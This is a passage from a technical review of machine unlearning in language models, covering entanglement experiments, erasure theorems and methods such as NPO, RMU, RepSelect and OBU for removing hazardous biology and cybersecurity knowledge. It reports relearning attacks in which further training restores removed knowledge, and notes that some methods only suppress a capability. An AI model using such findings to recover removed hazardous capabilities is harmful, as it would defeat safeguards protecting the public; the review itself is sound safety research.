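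Some unlearning methods look for such differences. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, assume that representations common to many texts are probably irrelevant to the fact they want to remove. They subtract these representations before calculating how to change the weights. In the France example, this should target the link to Paris and leave the general meaning of "capital" alone. *RepSelect* (2026) uses a similar step and reports that nearly every version of it worked better than omitting it.

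Removal may also last longer if it targets what is specific to the dangerous capability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that most of the variation in a model's representations lay along a few dominant directions shared by many different texts, and that unlearning mainly changed those directions. Further training often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions, but much less of the change along the minor ones. If this holds generally, a method that disrupts shared structure does more damage to other skills and is also easier to undo.

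The impossibility argument therefore works only if the useful skill depends on everything the dangerous skill depends on, not just some of it. This may be true of some pairs of skills, particularly when they rely on the same facts, but researchers would have to show it for each pair.

### An experiment that varied entanglement

If partial overlap matters, reducing it should make unlearning more selective. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. Earlier studies had used the same model throughout and varied the data or the algorithm, so either of those could have caused the differences they found.

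They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was all the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment served as adjacent knowledge. Everything else was the retain set.

Wybitul and colleagues varied the entanglement using Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training method that steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a small set of weights. They trained one model without SGTM and five others with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. Developers who use SGTM to remove a subject delete that small set of weights after training, but Wybitul and colleagues kept it, so all six models had some knowledge of biology for unlearning to remove.

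They then checked whether SGTM had separated biology from the other subjects. They took passages from two subjects at a time, ran them through the model, and averaged the final layer's activations to get one point per passage. This produced a cloud of points for each subject, which they compared using three metrics:

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds.
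- Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the clouds' average positions after a mathematical transformation that also captures differences in their shape.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

By all three metrics, biology became more separate as the share of SGTM training rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Biology separated from the adjacent subjects about two-thirds as much as from the retain set. The adjacent subjects also separated from the retain set, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this is because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology.

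Next, they applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, especially where its predictions are most confident, while training it on the retain set. Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) trains the model on the retain set while pushing its weights away from their original values. RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set in random directions. They tested four to six settings per method and ran each setting five times, for a total of 480 runs.

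The table compares the most disentangled models with the one that had no SGTM training. It shows the damage when each model has forgotten the same amount, measured as a 0.4 increase in average prediction error on biology (a 49% rise in perplexity).

| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, but margins of error overlap | Slightly lower, but margins of error overlap |
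| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |

The clearest evidence comes from WGA. The three models with the most SGTM training did much better than the other three, which matches the jump in separation between 40% and 60%. RMU did little damage to any of the models, roughly a hundredth as much as WDR on the retain set, so a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. The model with 20% SGTM training also broke the pattern under RMU, doing about as well as the most disentangled models. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's damage to adjacent subjects may have been too small to reveal an ordering.

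Adjacent subjects were the hardest test because they are closest to biology and none of the three methods trained on them, which left them unprotected during unlearning. The fourfold improvement under WGA is therefore encouraging for the vaccine case, although medicine and biology are much broader than vaccine design and pathogen enhancement.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone. Changing how the models were trained may also have affected other properties. Localization is an obvious candidate, because SGTM is designed to concentrate a subject in particular weights. The experiment is good evidence that entanglement contributes to collateral damage, but it does not show how much of the fourfold difference entanglement caused. The models were also very small, and the study measured prediction error rather than the ability to answer questions or complete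 tasks.

### The case for impossibility

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning has inherent limits as a way to control dangerous capabilities. The argument depends less on shared representations than on how capabilities arise. Unlike a fact, which may have an identifiable place in a network, a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields.

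They rank removal targets by difficulty. The effect of specific training examples is relatively easy to remove. General knowledge is harder to remove because many documents may have contributed to it. The hardest targets are knowledge whose danger depends on the context, and abilities that a model produces by combining knowledge with reasoning. A forget set can hardly represent such an ability, because no particular document taught it.

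A model may be able to reconstruct a dangerous capability from harmless pieces that a developer leaves in place, but removing those pieces also removes their beneficial uses. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of high school chemistry. Removing all of it would make it harder for a model to work out something dangerous, but would probably remove far too much.

Removing a dangerous capability can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. Here the useful skill is a safeguard that depends on the same facts as the dangerous one.

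Some experimental evidence supports recombination. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested several unlearning methods and found that models could often still recover the removed facts through related knowledge they had kept. With five of the methods, most of the models revealed more of the removed facts on questions that required several steps of reasoning than on direct questions. But recovering a single fact is much easier than rebuilding a complex skill. Barez and colleagues discuss the risk that models could reconstruct chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, but they don't demonstrate it experimentally.

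Shared structure also does not always rule out selective removal. To rebuild a capability, a model needs all the necessary pieces and must be able to combine them correctly. If one of those pieces is specialised knowledge that few harmless tasks require, a developer could remove it with little effect on useful skills. This would fail, as data filtering would, if the model could work out the missing piece itself, which becomes more likely as models get better at reasoning.

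Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning should be one part of a broader safety system. They consider it more promising for removing specific data, such as private records, and recommend developing other ways to control capabilities. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that selective removal can never work.

### Mathematical limits on erasure

Several theorems set limits on how much a model can keep when researchers erase something from it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers the removal of a concept, such as gender, from a set of representations. In its notation, X is the original representation, A is the concept and Z is the representation after erasure. Erasure is perfect if Z reveals nothing at all about A. The most information that Z can then keep about X is given by:

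I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information that Z and X have in common. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains when the concept is already known. The theorem assumes that:

- the erasure process can use only X, so Z depends on the concept only through X
- there are finitely many possible representations and concept values
- no representation belongs to more than one concept group
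- there are more possible representations than concept values.

Under these conditions, perfect erasure is always possible. Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two for each of two groups. Each carries one bit about its group and one bit about which member of the group it is. An erasure process could map the first member of either group to one output and the second member of either group to another. The output would contain no information about the group but would keep the other bit.

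In this example, erasure removes exactly the one bit that encoded the concept. The paper shows how to reach this limit when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning they have the same number of representations and the same set of probabilities. When the distributions are not permutations of each other, perfect erasure is still possible but removes more information.

The theorem therefore does not imply that erasing a concept must destroy all related information, but it also does not guarantee that the most useful information survives, because its measure of information weights every bit equally. The theorem applies to a labelled attribute of a representation, whereas pathogen enhancement is a skill that a model exercises over many steps, and nobody has a complete set of labels for it.

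*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests how erasing a concept affects useful content that depends on it. The experiment used artificial data with several useful variables and made one of them increasingly dependent on the erased concept. Erasure remained effective throughout, and the independent variables stayed almost perfectly recoverable. The dependent variable deteriorated gradually as the link grew stronger, with only a small loss when the link was weak.

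Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, prove a limit that applies more directly to unlearning, although for models that generate images. They treat a concept such as "horse" as a region in the space of activations. The entanglement coefficient, κ, is the fraction of that region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. Their theorem is:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) ÷ L

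Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces a horse after unlearning, and γ is a limit on how far the activations for other concepts move on average. L is the most the probability of producing a concept can change per unit of movement in activations. If κ is above zero, a developer cannot have both perfect erasure (ε = 0) and no movement in the activations for other concepts (γ = 0).

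The proof assumes that small movements in activations cause only small changes in the images, and that successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least a minimum distance. It also uses a third assumption to derive the share of other prompts affected from the overlap between regions. Wang and colleagues checked the first assumption on ordinary variations in prompts and the second on six methods for erasing horses, and both held.

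The theorem sets a minimum for how far other activations move, but not for how much worse the model gets at drawing donkeys. To measure the damage, Wang and colleagues tested 13 unlearning methods on the image model Stable Diffusion. The table shows results for STEREO, a particularly aggressive method. The third column gives the model's success at drawing related concepts as a percentage of its success before unlearning.

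| Erased concept | Estimated overlap (κ) | Related concepts preserved | Movement of related activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 75.9 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 257.0 |

The estimated overlap for dogs is about 3.3 times that for castles, and activations for related concepts moved about 3.4 times as far, which fits the theorem well. But STEREO also removed two-thirds of the model's ability to draw things related to castles, despite the small overlap. Other methods were far more selective. TRUST prevented 94.2% of direct requests from producing the target, averaged over the five concepts, and preserved 76.4% of the model's ability to draw related ones. No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on preservation.

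Wang and colleagues ran these experiments on everyday objects and did not test harmful content. The theorem supports the view that overlap makes some damage unavoidable, but the differences between methods show that the choice of method can prevent much of the damage seen in practice.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, prove a related result for models that process both images and text. They distinguish knowledge a model gained in pretraining from knowledge a developer added later through fine-tuning. Added knowledge can cost nothing to remove, because the developer can go back to the earlier version of the model. For knowledge from pretraining, if g is the required drop in the model's score on the target, the loss on other knowledge is at least:

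μg² ÷ 2K² − eg ÷ K

Here, μ, K and e are constants from the proof's assumptions. The expression is positive only when g is greater than 2Ke ÷ μ, so the theorem guarantees a loss only if the model has to forget more than a certain amount.

Chew and colleagues also used the same unlearning method and settings to remove real faces and landmarks, which the models had learned in pretraining, and invented ones, which the researchers had added. Performance on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. Most hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, so good results on invented facts, including those in LACUNA, may not carry over to it.

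### Failures that drugs and models have in common

Linezolid's effect on mitochondria has the closest parallel in unlearning. The drug acts on a structure that bacteria and patients share. Similarly, erasing horses from an image model makes it worse at generating donkeys because the two concepts have overlapping activations. In both cases, stronger interventions do more damage, so a milder one may be safer but less effective.

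Unlearning studies have tested only whether models keep their general knowledge, which can make removal look more selective than it is. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) added a test of safe questions close to the hazardous ones. A language model wrote 100 such questions for biology and 100 for cybersecurity, spread over 25 topics in each.

After RMU, Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score again barely changed, and even its score on MMLU's high school and college biology questions fell only from 72.0% to 69.2%. But its score on the closely related safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. Some of those questions may be flawed, because no human expert checked them. An expert did check the cybersecurity questions, and the model's score on those fell similarly, from 96% to 46%.

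A retain set can also fail the way the safeners did when they protected ryegrass as well as cereals. It is supposed to protect useful knowledge, but the WMDP paper found that a retain set too similar to the forget set can protect the hazardous knowledge too.

Herbicide resistance is a looser analogy for relearning. In both cases the treatment works at first and its effect later fades. But blackgrass becomes resistant because the plants that survive spraying reproduce, and a farmer cannot stop them. A model's weights change only if someone trains it further, which a developer can prevent by keeping control of the weights.

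The delayed harm from fialuridine has no well-documented equivalent in unlearning. Barez and colleagues warn that damage can accumulate over repeated rounds of unlearning, because each round starts with a model that earlier rounds have weakened. This resembles the effect of a patient's cumulative dose, but they do not measure the damage. A single round of unlearning should do its damage immediately, so a developer who runs the right tests can find it before releasing the model.

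### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers can study a network far more thoroughly than doctors can study a patient. They can copy it, record its activations, ask it the same questions before and after a change, and restore the original if the change does harm. The developers of the drug fialuridine couldn't do this with patients, and relied on animals whose mitochondria may have differed from those of humans.

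Developers can also retrain a network to create a difference between the dangerous capability and the useful skills. Wybitul and colleagues did this with SGTM, as did Anthropic and its collaborators with GRAM's removable parts. The closest equivalent in agriculture is the soybean genetically modified to tolerate glyphosate, but doctors generally cannot modify a patient to suit a drug.

In other ways, selective removal is harder for models. Evolution has already made a bacterium different from its host, but a network learns vaccine design and pathogen enhancement together, and nothing in ordinary training requires it to keep them apart. The developer has to draw the line between them by choosing the forget set and the retain set. Experts may disagree about where that line belongs, as the changes to the WMDP questions show.

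A drug's selectivity also does not depend on anyone's intentions. Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls properly, whoever prescribes it. Kale and Harris, by contrast, define a dual-use concept as one whose harm depends on context, framing, intent and how someone combines it with other concepts. The same explanation of a software vulnerability may help a security engineer fix it or an intruder exploit it.

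Sometimes the wording of a request reveals its purpose, and a model can learn to respond accordingly. But if an engineer and an intruder send exactly the same request, the network computes the same activations for both, so no change to its weights can make it help one and refuse the other. Barez and colleagues call for access controls that take context into account, because knowledge that is safe with trusted users may be dangerous with others.

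## Editing a trained model's weights

Most unlearning methods change the weights of a trained model. The simplest make the model worse at predicting the forget set, then try to repair any other damage. More recent methods try to identify in advance which changes would harm useful knowledge, and avoid them. Preventing damage matters in the vaccine case because a developer can repair only the damage that the retain set reveals, and no retain set covers everything a vaccine researcher might ask.

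### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradients show how a small change to each weight would alter the model's prediction error. Ordinary training uses them to reduce the error, while gradient ascent uses them to increase it on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss, the quantity the algorithm tries to make as small as possible, as:

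L(GA) = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text y after the prompt x. This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so the algorithm keeps making full-sized changes for passages the model can no longer predict. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent alone, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and its answers became gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can prevent this, but the right time to stop varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

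Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the process down. It comes from a technique for training models on human preferences, in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and does without the preferred ones. Its loss is:

L(NPO) = (2 ÷ β) × average of log(1 + (π ÷ π₀)^β)

π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same text, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, except that each example has a weighting:

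w = 2π^β ÷ (π^β + π₀^β)

At the start π equals π₀, so w is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. If β is 1, w drops to 0.18 when the probability of a passage has fallen to a tenth of its original value. At a hundredth, w is 0.02 and the passage has almost no further effect on the weights.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance between the new weights and the old ones grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

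They then tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They aimed to make a model forget some of these authors so thoroughly that a statistical test could not distinguish its answers from those of a model never trained on them. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed this test and kept most of the model's general performance. Training on the retain set also improved forgetting, up to a point. The researchers suspect that it preserved the ordinary form of an answer while NPO changed the facts.

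These fictional authors, like the invented personal details in LACUNA, are an easy target for removal. NPO controls how strongly each passage affects training, but it does not distinguish the hazardous representations behind a passage from the others. Like gradient ascent, it can therefore weaken representations the model needs for harmless text.

### RMU

Li and colleagues designed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) in 2024 to disrupt a model's activations instead of its predictions. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses one layer, and picks a random direction in the space of that layer's activations. Training then repeats three steps:

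1. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far its activations are from a distant point in the random direction.
2. Run harmless text through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
3. Change the weights to reduce both distances.

The loss is the sum of the two distances:

L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

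Here h(t) is the activation for token t in the model being changed, h₀(t) is the activation for the same token in the frozen copy, and the double bars denote length. The vector u is the random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how much the retain set counts. For Zephyr-7B, the team took activations from layer 7, set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

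An earlier version steered activations towards those a novice might produce, but the team found that this worked because it made the activations larger, so the direction does not matter. Later layers have trouble processing such large activations, and the model can no longer process the text properly.

RMU was much better than the three other methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B. It lowered the model's WMDP biology score much further than the others did and barely changed its MMLU score. Those three methods left the biology score between 43.8% and 59.5% and lowered the MMLU score to between 40.7% and 51.2%.

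The second half of the loss, however, protects only text similar to the retain set, which consisted of general Wikipedia articles. Scores on subjects close to the hazardous material fell in all three models the team tested. The table gives scores before and after RMU, in per cent.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
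| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU overall | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

For every point RMU took off the hazardous biology score, Zephyr-7B lost 0.82 points in introductory virology, Yi-34B lost 0.78 and Mixtral lost 0.38. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method "unlearns too much". They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

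The evidence on whether RMU removes knowledge is mixed. Simple classifiers trained on the altered model's activations did only slightly better than guessing on WMDP questions, which suggests the answers were no longer easy to read from those activations. But when the team trained an RMU model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered. They say RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. They focused on models whose weights stay with the developer, which outsiders cannot freely train this way.

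### Avoiding damage in the first place

RMU and many similar methods disrupt the model and use the retain set to limit or repair the damage. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, Filip Sondej and colleagues argue that methods should avoid the damage in the first place. A model's weights are the product of very expensive training, so they are difficult to restore after careless changes, and the retain set will not catch all the damage.

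Their first remedy was Disruption Masking, which changes a weight only if the same change would improve predictions on the retain set. They combined it with a technique that simulates relearning during training, and the combination outperformed the previous best method by 40%. But in the discussion below the report, a team member agreed that the fall in WMDP accuracy was "underwhelming" and said the main reason was that the method still wasn't selective enough.

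Considering each weight separately proved too narrow, because the damage from editing runs along whole rows and columns of a layer's weights. These weights form a grid, in which each weight links one incoming activation to one output. For a single token, the gradient for a weight is the incoming activation multiplied by an error signal for the output. If an activation is involved in many unrelated facts, every weight attached to it is therefore risky to change.

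Sondej and Yang demonstrated this in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* with the fact that Paris is the capital of France. They used a fact about Italy to decide which changes to block and a fact about Spain to measure the damage. Blocking whole rows and columns instead of individual weights reduced the damage to the Spanish fact from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the French fact.

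A single activation can still help encode several ideas, some relevant and some not. The full CIR method therefore removes directions, which are combinations of many activations. It subtracts the average activation and the 24 most common directions from the activations, and the 36 most common directions from the error signals.

Sondej and Yang also linked damage to whether removal lasts. They ran unlearning 50 times, each time followed by the same relearning test. What a model forgot before its error on the retain set had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten, but most of what it forgot afterwards came back. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models and data.

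With that limit on damage, CIR lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, measured after relearning, by 80 times as much as the best existing method on hazardous biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. The conference abstract gives these multiples as 30 and 6. Under the same limit, no existing method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the researchers let those methods do 30 times as much damage.

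### How RepSelect chooses what to edit

In 2026, Sondej, Yang and Adam Mahdi developed CIR into Representation Selectivity, or RepSelect. Both methods use the principal components of the activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

For hazardous biology text, the strongest components correspond to general words on the subject, such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", or to very common words such as "the". The weakest correspond to narrow technical details. Papers on vaccines also discuss viruses and RNA, so changing how a layer responds to the strongest components will also affect how the model processes those papers.

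*RepSelect* reports that, in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 19.3% of the variation in activations on the forget set and 4.5% on the retain set, which was ordinary biology text from the web. The hundred or so weakest directions analysed accounted for 5.0% and 3.6%. The average strong direction therefore accounted for about 13 times as much of the retain set's variation as the average weak one.

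The forget set used the strong directions 4.3 times as much as the retain set did, but the weak ones only 1.4 times as much. These figures do not quite support the team's description of the weak directions as specific to the forget set. The better argument for editing weak directions is that many small changes in directions that benign text hardly uses do less harm than one large change in a direction it uses constantly. Dividing the edit along each direction by the retain set's variation along it weakens the target as much as possible for a given change in behaviour on the retain set.

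RepSelect puts this into practice by damping the strong directions. If a is an activation, the damped version a′ is:

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λmin ÷ λi)(a · vi)vi

The sum runs over the k strongest directions, 512 by default. Each vi is one of these directions, and λi is its singular value, which measures how strongly it appears in the gradients. λmin is the smallest of the k singular values. The formula reduces each of the k directions in proportion to its strength, except the weakest, which it leaves unchanged along with everything outside the k directions.

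A made-up example with three directions shows the effect:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Activation on hazardous text | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Share kept | 1 ÷ 10 | 1 ÷ 4 | 1 ÷ 1 |
| Damped activation | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose a harmless passage has the activation (10, 4, 0). An edit affects each passage in proportion to the dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers) of the passage's activation and the activation used to make the edit. Without damping, the dot product is 152 for the hazardous text and 116 for the harmless passage, so the edit affects the harmless passage 76% as much as its target. With damping, the dot products are 50 and 14, so the harmless passage is affected 28% as much. The damped edit has about a third of the effect on the target, so the developer would have to scale it up, but it would still do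 much less collateral damage for the same amount of forgetting.

The full method damps both the incoming activations and the error signals. It first trains a small add-on that brings out the unwanted behaviour, so that the gradients target this behaviour and not something harmless. It then goes through the forget set once, adds up the gradients, damps them and changes the weights in a single step. The add-on is not part of the finished model.

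The team also measured where other methods make their changes by calculating how much of each edit along the 400 strongest directions fell in the top 50. An even spread would put 12.5% there. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 33% to 41% for NPO and three other unlearning methods, 34% for the relearning test, and about 6% for RepSelect.

Relearning and ordinary unlearning mostly change the same directions, which may explain why relearning reverses ordinary unlearning so readily. The 6% figure confirms that RepSelect works as designed, but it is not independent evidence that the forgetting will last. The gap was narrower on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where the other methods put 25% to 41% of the edit in the top 50 directions and RepSelect put 11% or 12%.

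### How much RepSelect removed

The main experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On each model, the team ran unlearning separately for five datasets: hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about ten famous people, answers that encouraged animal abuse, and sycophantic answers. They compared RepSelect with five other methods, including NPO and RMU, and tuned each one over 30 trials.

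The team held every method to the same disruption limit. They stopped the unlearning when the model's predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages had moved more than 0.01 from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. They then ran a relearning test on separate material of the same kind and recorded the highest probability per token that the model gave to the answers it was supposed to have lost.

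In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect produced a lasting drop in this probability that was 4 to 40 times as large as the best other method's, with a median of 10 times. On hazardous biology with Llama, the probability after relearning was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% after NPO and 3.8% after RepSelect. Llama's MMLU score fell only from 64.0% to 63.8%. The forgetting also persisted after compression to 4 bits, which left the probability at 1.9%.

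The large multiples partly reflect how little the other methods achieved within the limit. On the animal abuse data, RepSelect's lasting reduction was only about 13%. *RepSelect* points out that this compounds over a long answer, since 0.87 to the 50th power is about 0.1%. But an unwanted answer can be worded differently from the test answer, so the behaviour does not necessarily become a thousand times rarer.

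To see whether the other methods would work better with a looser limit, the team repeated the hazardous biology test on Llama with limits from 0.003 to 0.3. None of the other methods got the probability below 11%, even at the loosest limit. RepSelect reached 7.7% at the tightest limit and 0.5% at the loosest, but at the loosest its MMLU score fell from 71.3% to 49.4%. The baseline score in this test was higher than in the main experiment. RepSelect therefore offers a better trade-off between removal and damage, but it still harms the model when the limit is loose enough.

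The forget set also makes this test easier than a developer's real task. For hazardous knowledge, the team chose WMDP questions with short answers and had a language model write three simple sentences stating each answer. They used the sentences for every question in unlearning, including the questions in the final test. RMU's forget set, by contrast, consisted of research papers and other documents on the same topics, because Li and colleagues wanted to remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples. The results show that RepSelect can remove listed facts so that they are hard to relearn, but they don't show that it removes hazardous facts missing from the list.

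Writing the sentences plainly also helped, because unnecessary words in the forget set greatly increased the damage. Sondej and Yang note that removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge more fully would require unlearning far more facts, and that experts would have to write the material and control access to it.

### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

RepSelect's main version uses the forget set to find the directions to avoid, while Ronchetti's Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) uses 2,076 benign questions from ConceptGuard, the benchmark that pairs harmful and benign uses of the same concept. OBU runs these questions through the model, records the activations entering the layers it will edit, and finds the smallest set of principal directions that accounts for 95% of the activations' squared length. These directions span a protected subspace, and OBU forbids any change along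 them.

Let V be a grid of numbers whose columns are the protected directions, each of length one and at right angles to the rest. The projector P = I − VVᵀ takes an activation, removes the part inside the subspace and keeps the remainder. OBU applies P to the activation before applying the edit ΔW. An activation h inside the subspace is some combination of the protected directions, written Vc, and VᵀV = I because of how V is built. So:

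Ph = Vc − V(VᵀV)c = Vc − Vc = 0

ΔW(Ph) = 0

The edit therefore has no effect on h, however large ΔW is. In the three-direction example, if harmless questions use only the first two directions, P turns (10, 4, 6) into (0, 0, 6). An edit built from (0, 0, 6) has no effect on the harmless passage (10, 4, 0).

The guarantee has several gaps. Real activations rarely lie entirely inside the subspace, and OBU can change the model's response to the part outside. With a 95% threshold, up to 5% of the squared length lies outside on average, or about 22% of the length. A harmless activation of (10, 4, 1) has less than 1% of its squared length outside the subspace, but the edit would still affect it 17% as much as it affects the hazardous text.

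The subspace is also built from only 2,076 questions, and other harmless questions may use directions that these did not. The proof covers one layer at a time, so if the remainder changes a layer's output, later layers receive activations that differ from the ones used to build their protected subspaces.

### OBU's uneven results

Ronchetti tested two versions. Projected LoRA trains a small set of additional weights by gradient ascent on 800 passages about cyberattacks, with the projector in place, then merges those weights into the model. The closed-form version, which involves no training, identifies the main directions in the activations on hazardous text and subtracts the layer's response to them, except where this would affect the protected subspace.

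The table shows the results, in per cent, with the 95% threshold. Harmful compliance is the share of 519 harmful ConceptGuard requests that the model answers instead of refusing, calculated here from the published scores.

| Model and version | Harmful compliance | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, closed-form | 22.5 → 22.2 | 49.3 → 48.2 | 73.9 → 73.2 |
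| Gemma-3-4B, LoRA | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, closed-form | 30.6 → 40.8 | 41.1 → 39.1 | 57.1 → 54.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, LoRA | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, closed-form | 78.0 → 73.2 | 38.4 → 31.5 | 52.4 → 41.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B, LoRA | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B, closed-form | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 41.6 | 58.0 → 57.3 |

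Projected LoRA on Qwen gave the best result, cutting harmful compliance by more than four-fifths. But Qwen's WMDP score fell by only 1.3 points, so it could still recognise nearly as many hazardous facts as before. The closed-form version made Gemma comply with more harmful requests.

Ronchetti concludes that OBU mainly steers a model towards refusing. Projected LoRA makes hazardous continuations less likely, so a model that already sometimes refuses does so more often. SmolLM almost never refused beforehand, so it had little tendency to strengthen. In the terms used for other safeguards, OBU suppresses the dangerous capability rather than removing it.

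OBU seems to have spared useful knowledge largely by removing little. On Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM, the WMDP score fell by about two points at most. On Granite, Projected LoRA lowered WMDP by 10.3 points, but it also lowered MMLU by 20.1. Changing the threshold for the protected subspace produced the same pattern. With the closed-form version on Gemma, a 90% threshold lowered WMDP by 6.1 points and MMLU by 7.5. A 99% threshold, which protected more of the model, lowered MMLU by only 0.6 points but WMDP by only 1.0.

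OBU's perfect or near-perfect record on benign questions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ronchetti counts a question as a success if the model answers instead of refusing, even if the answer is wrong. In a separate test on Qwen, a control version without the projector refused no additional benign questions either, so the measure did not show that the projector had spared anything.

The projector did help with direct harmful requests, where Qwen complied 1.5% of the time with Projected LoRA and 4.2% with the control. But when harmless examples came before the request, Qwen complied 10% to 16% of the time with Projected LoRA and less than 1% with the control. Ronchetti suggests that the control had also damaged the model's ability to process the harmless examples. If so, a stricter test of benign answers should reveal the damage.

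OBU's resistance to relearning is also weak evidence. The test used Qwen, and both versions had lowered its WMDP score by only about one point, so relearning had little to restore.

### Which directions are safe to edit

RepSelect treats a direction as safe to edit if it is weak in the forget set. But a direction may be strong there because it encodes the hazard itself, in which case RepSelect would damp the most useful part of the edit. It may also edit a weak direction that encodes specialised knowledge vaccine researchers need. OBU tests for harmless uses more directly, treating a direction as safe to edit if the model hardly uses it on matched harmless questions. However, it cannot edit anything those questions share with harmful ones, even if the dangerous skill depends mainly on that shared part.

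The two approaches are closer than they first appear, because the RepSelect team now recommends a variant that takes the directions from the retain set and squares the singular values. If the numbers in the earlier example came from a retain set, this would turn (10, 4, 6) into (0.1, 0.25, 6), which is almost the same as OBU's (0, 0, 6). With squared values, the retain-set version did better than the forget-set version on famous people, animal abuse and sycophancy, but on hazardous knowledge, measured by WMDP, the two were within 0.8 percentage points of each other.

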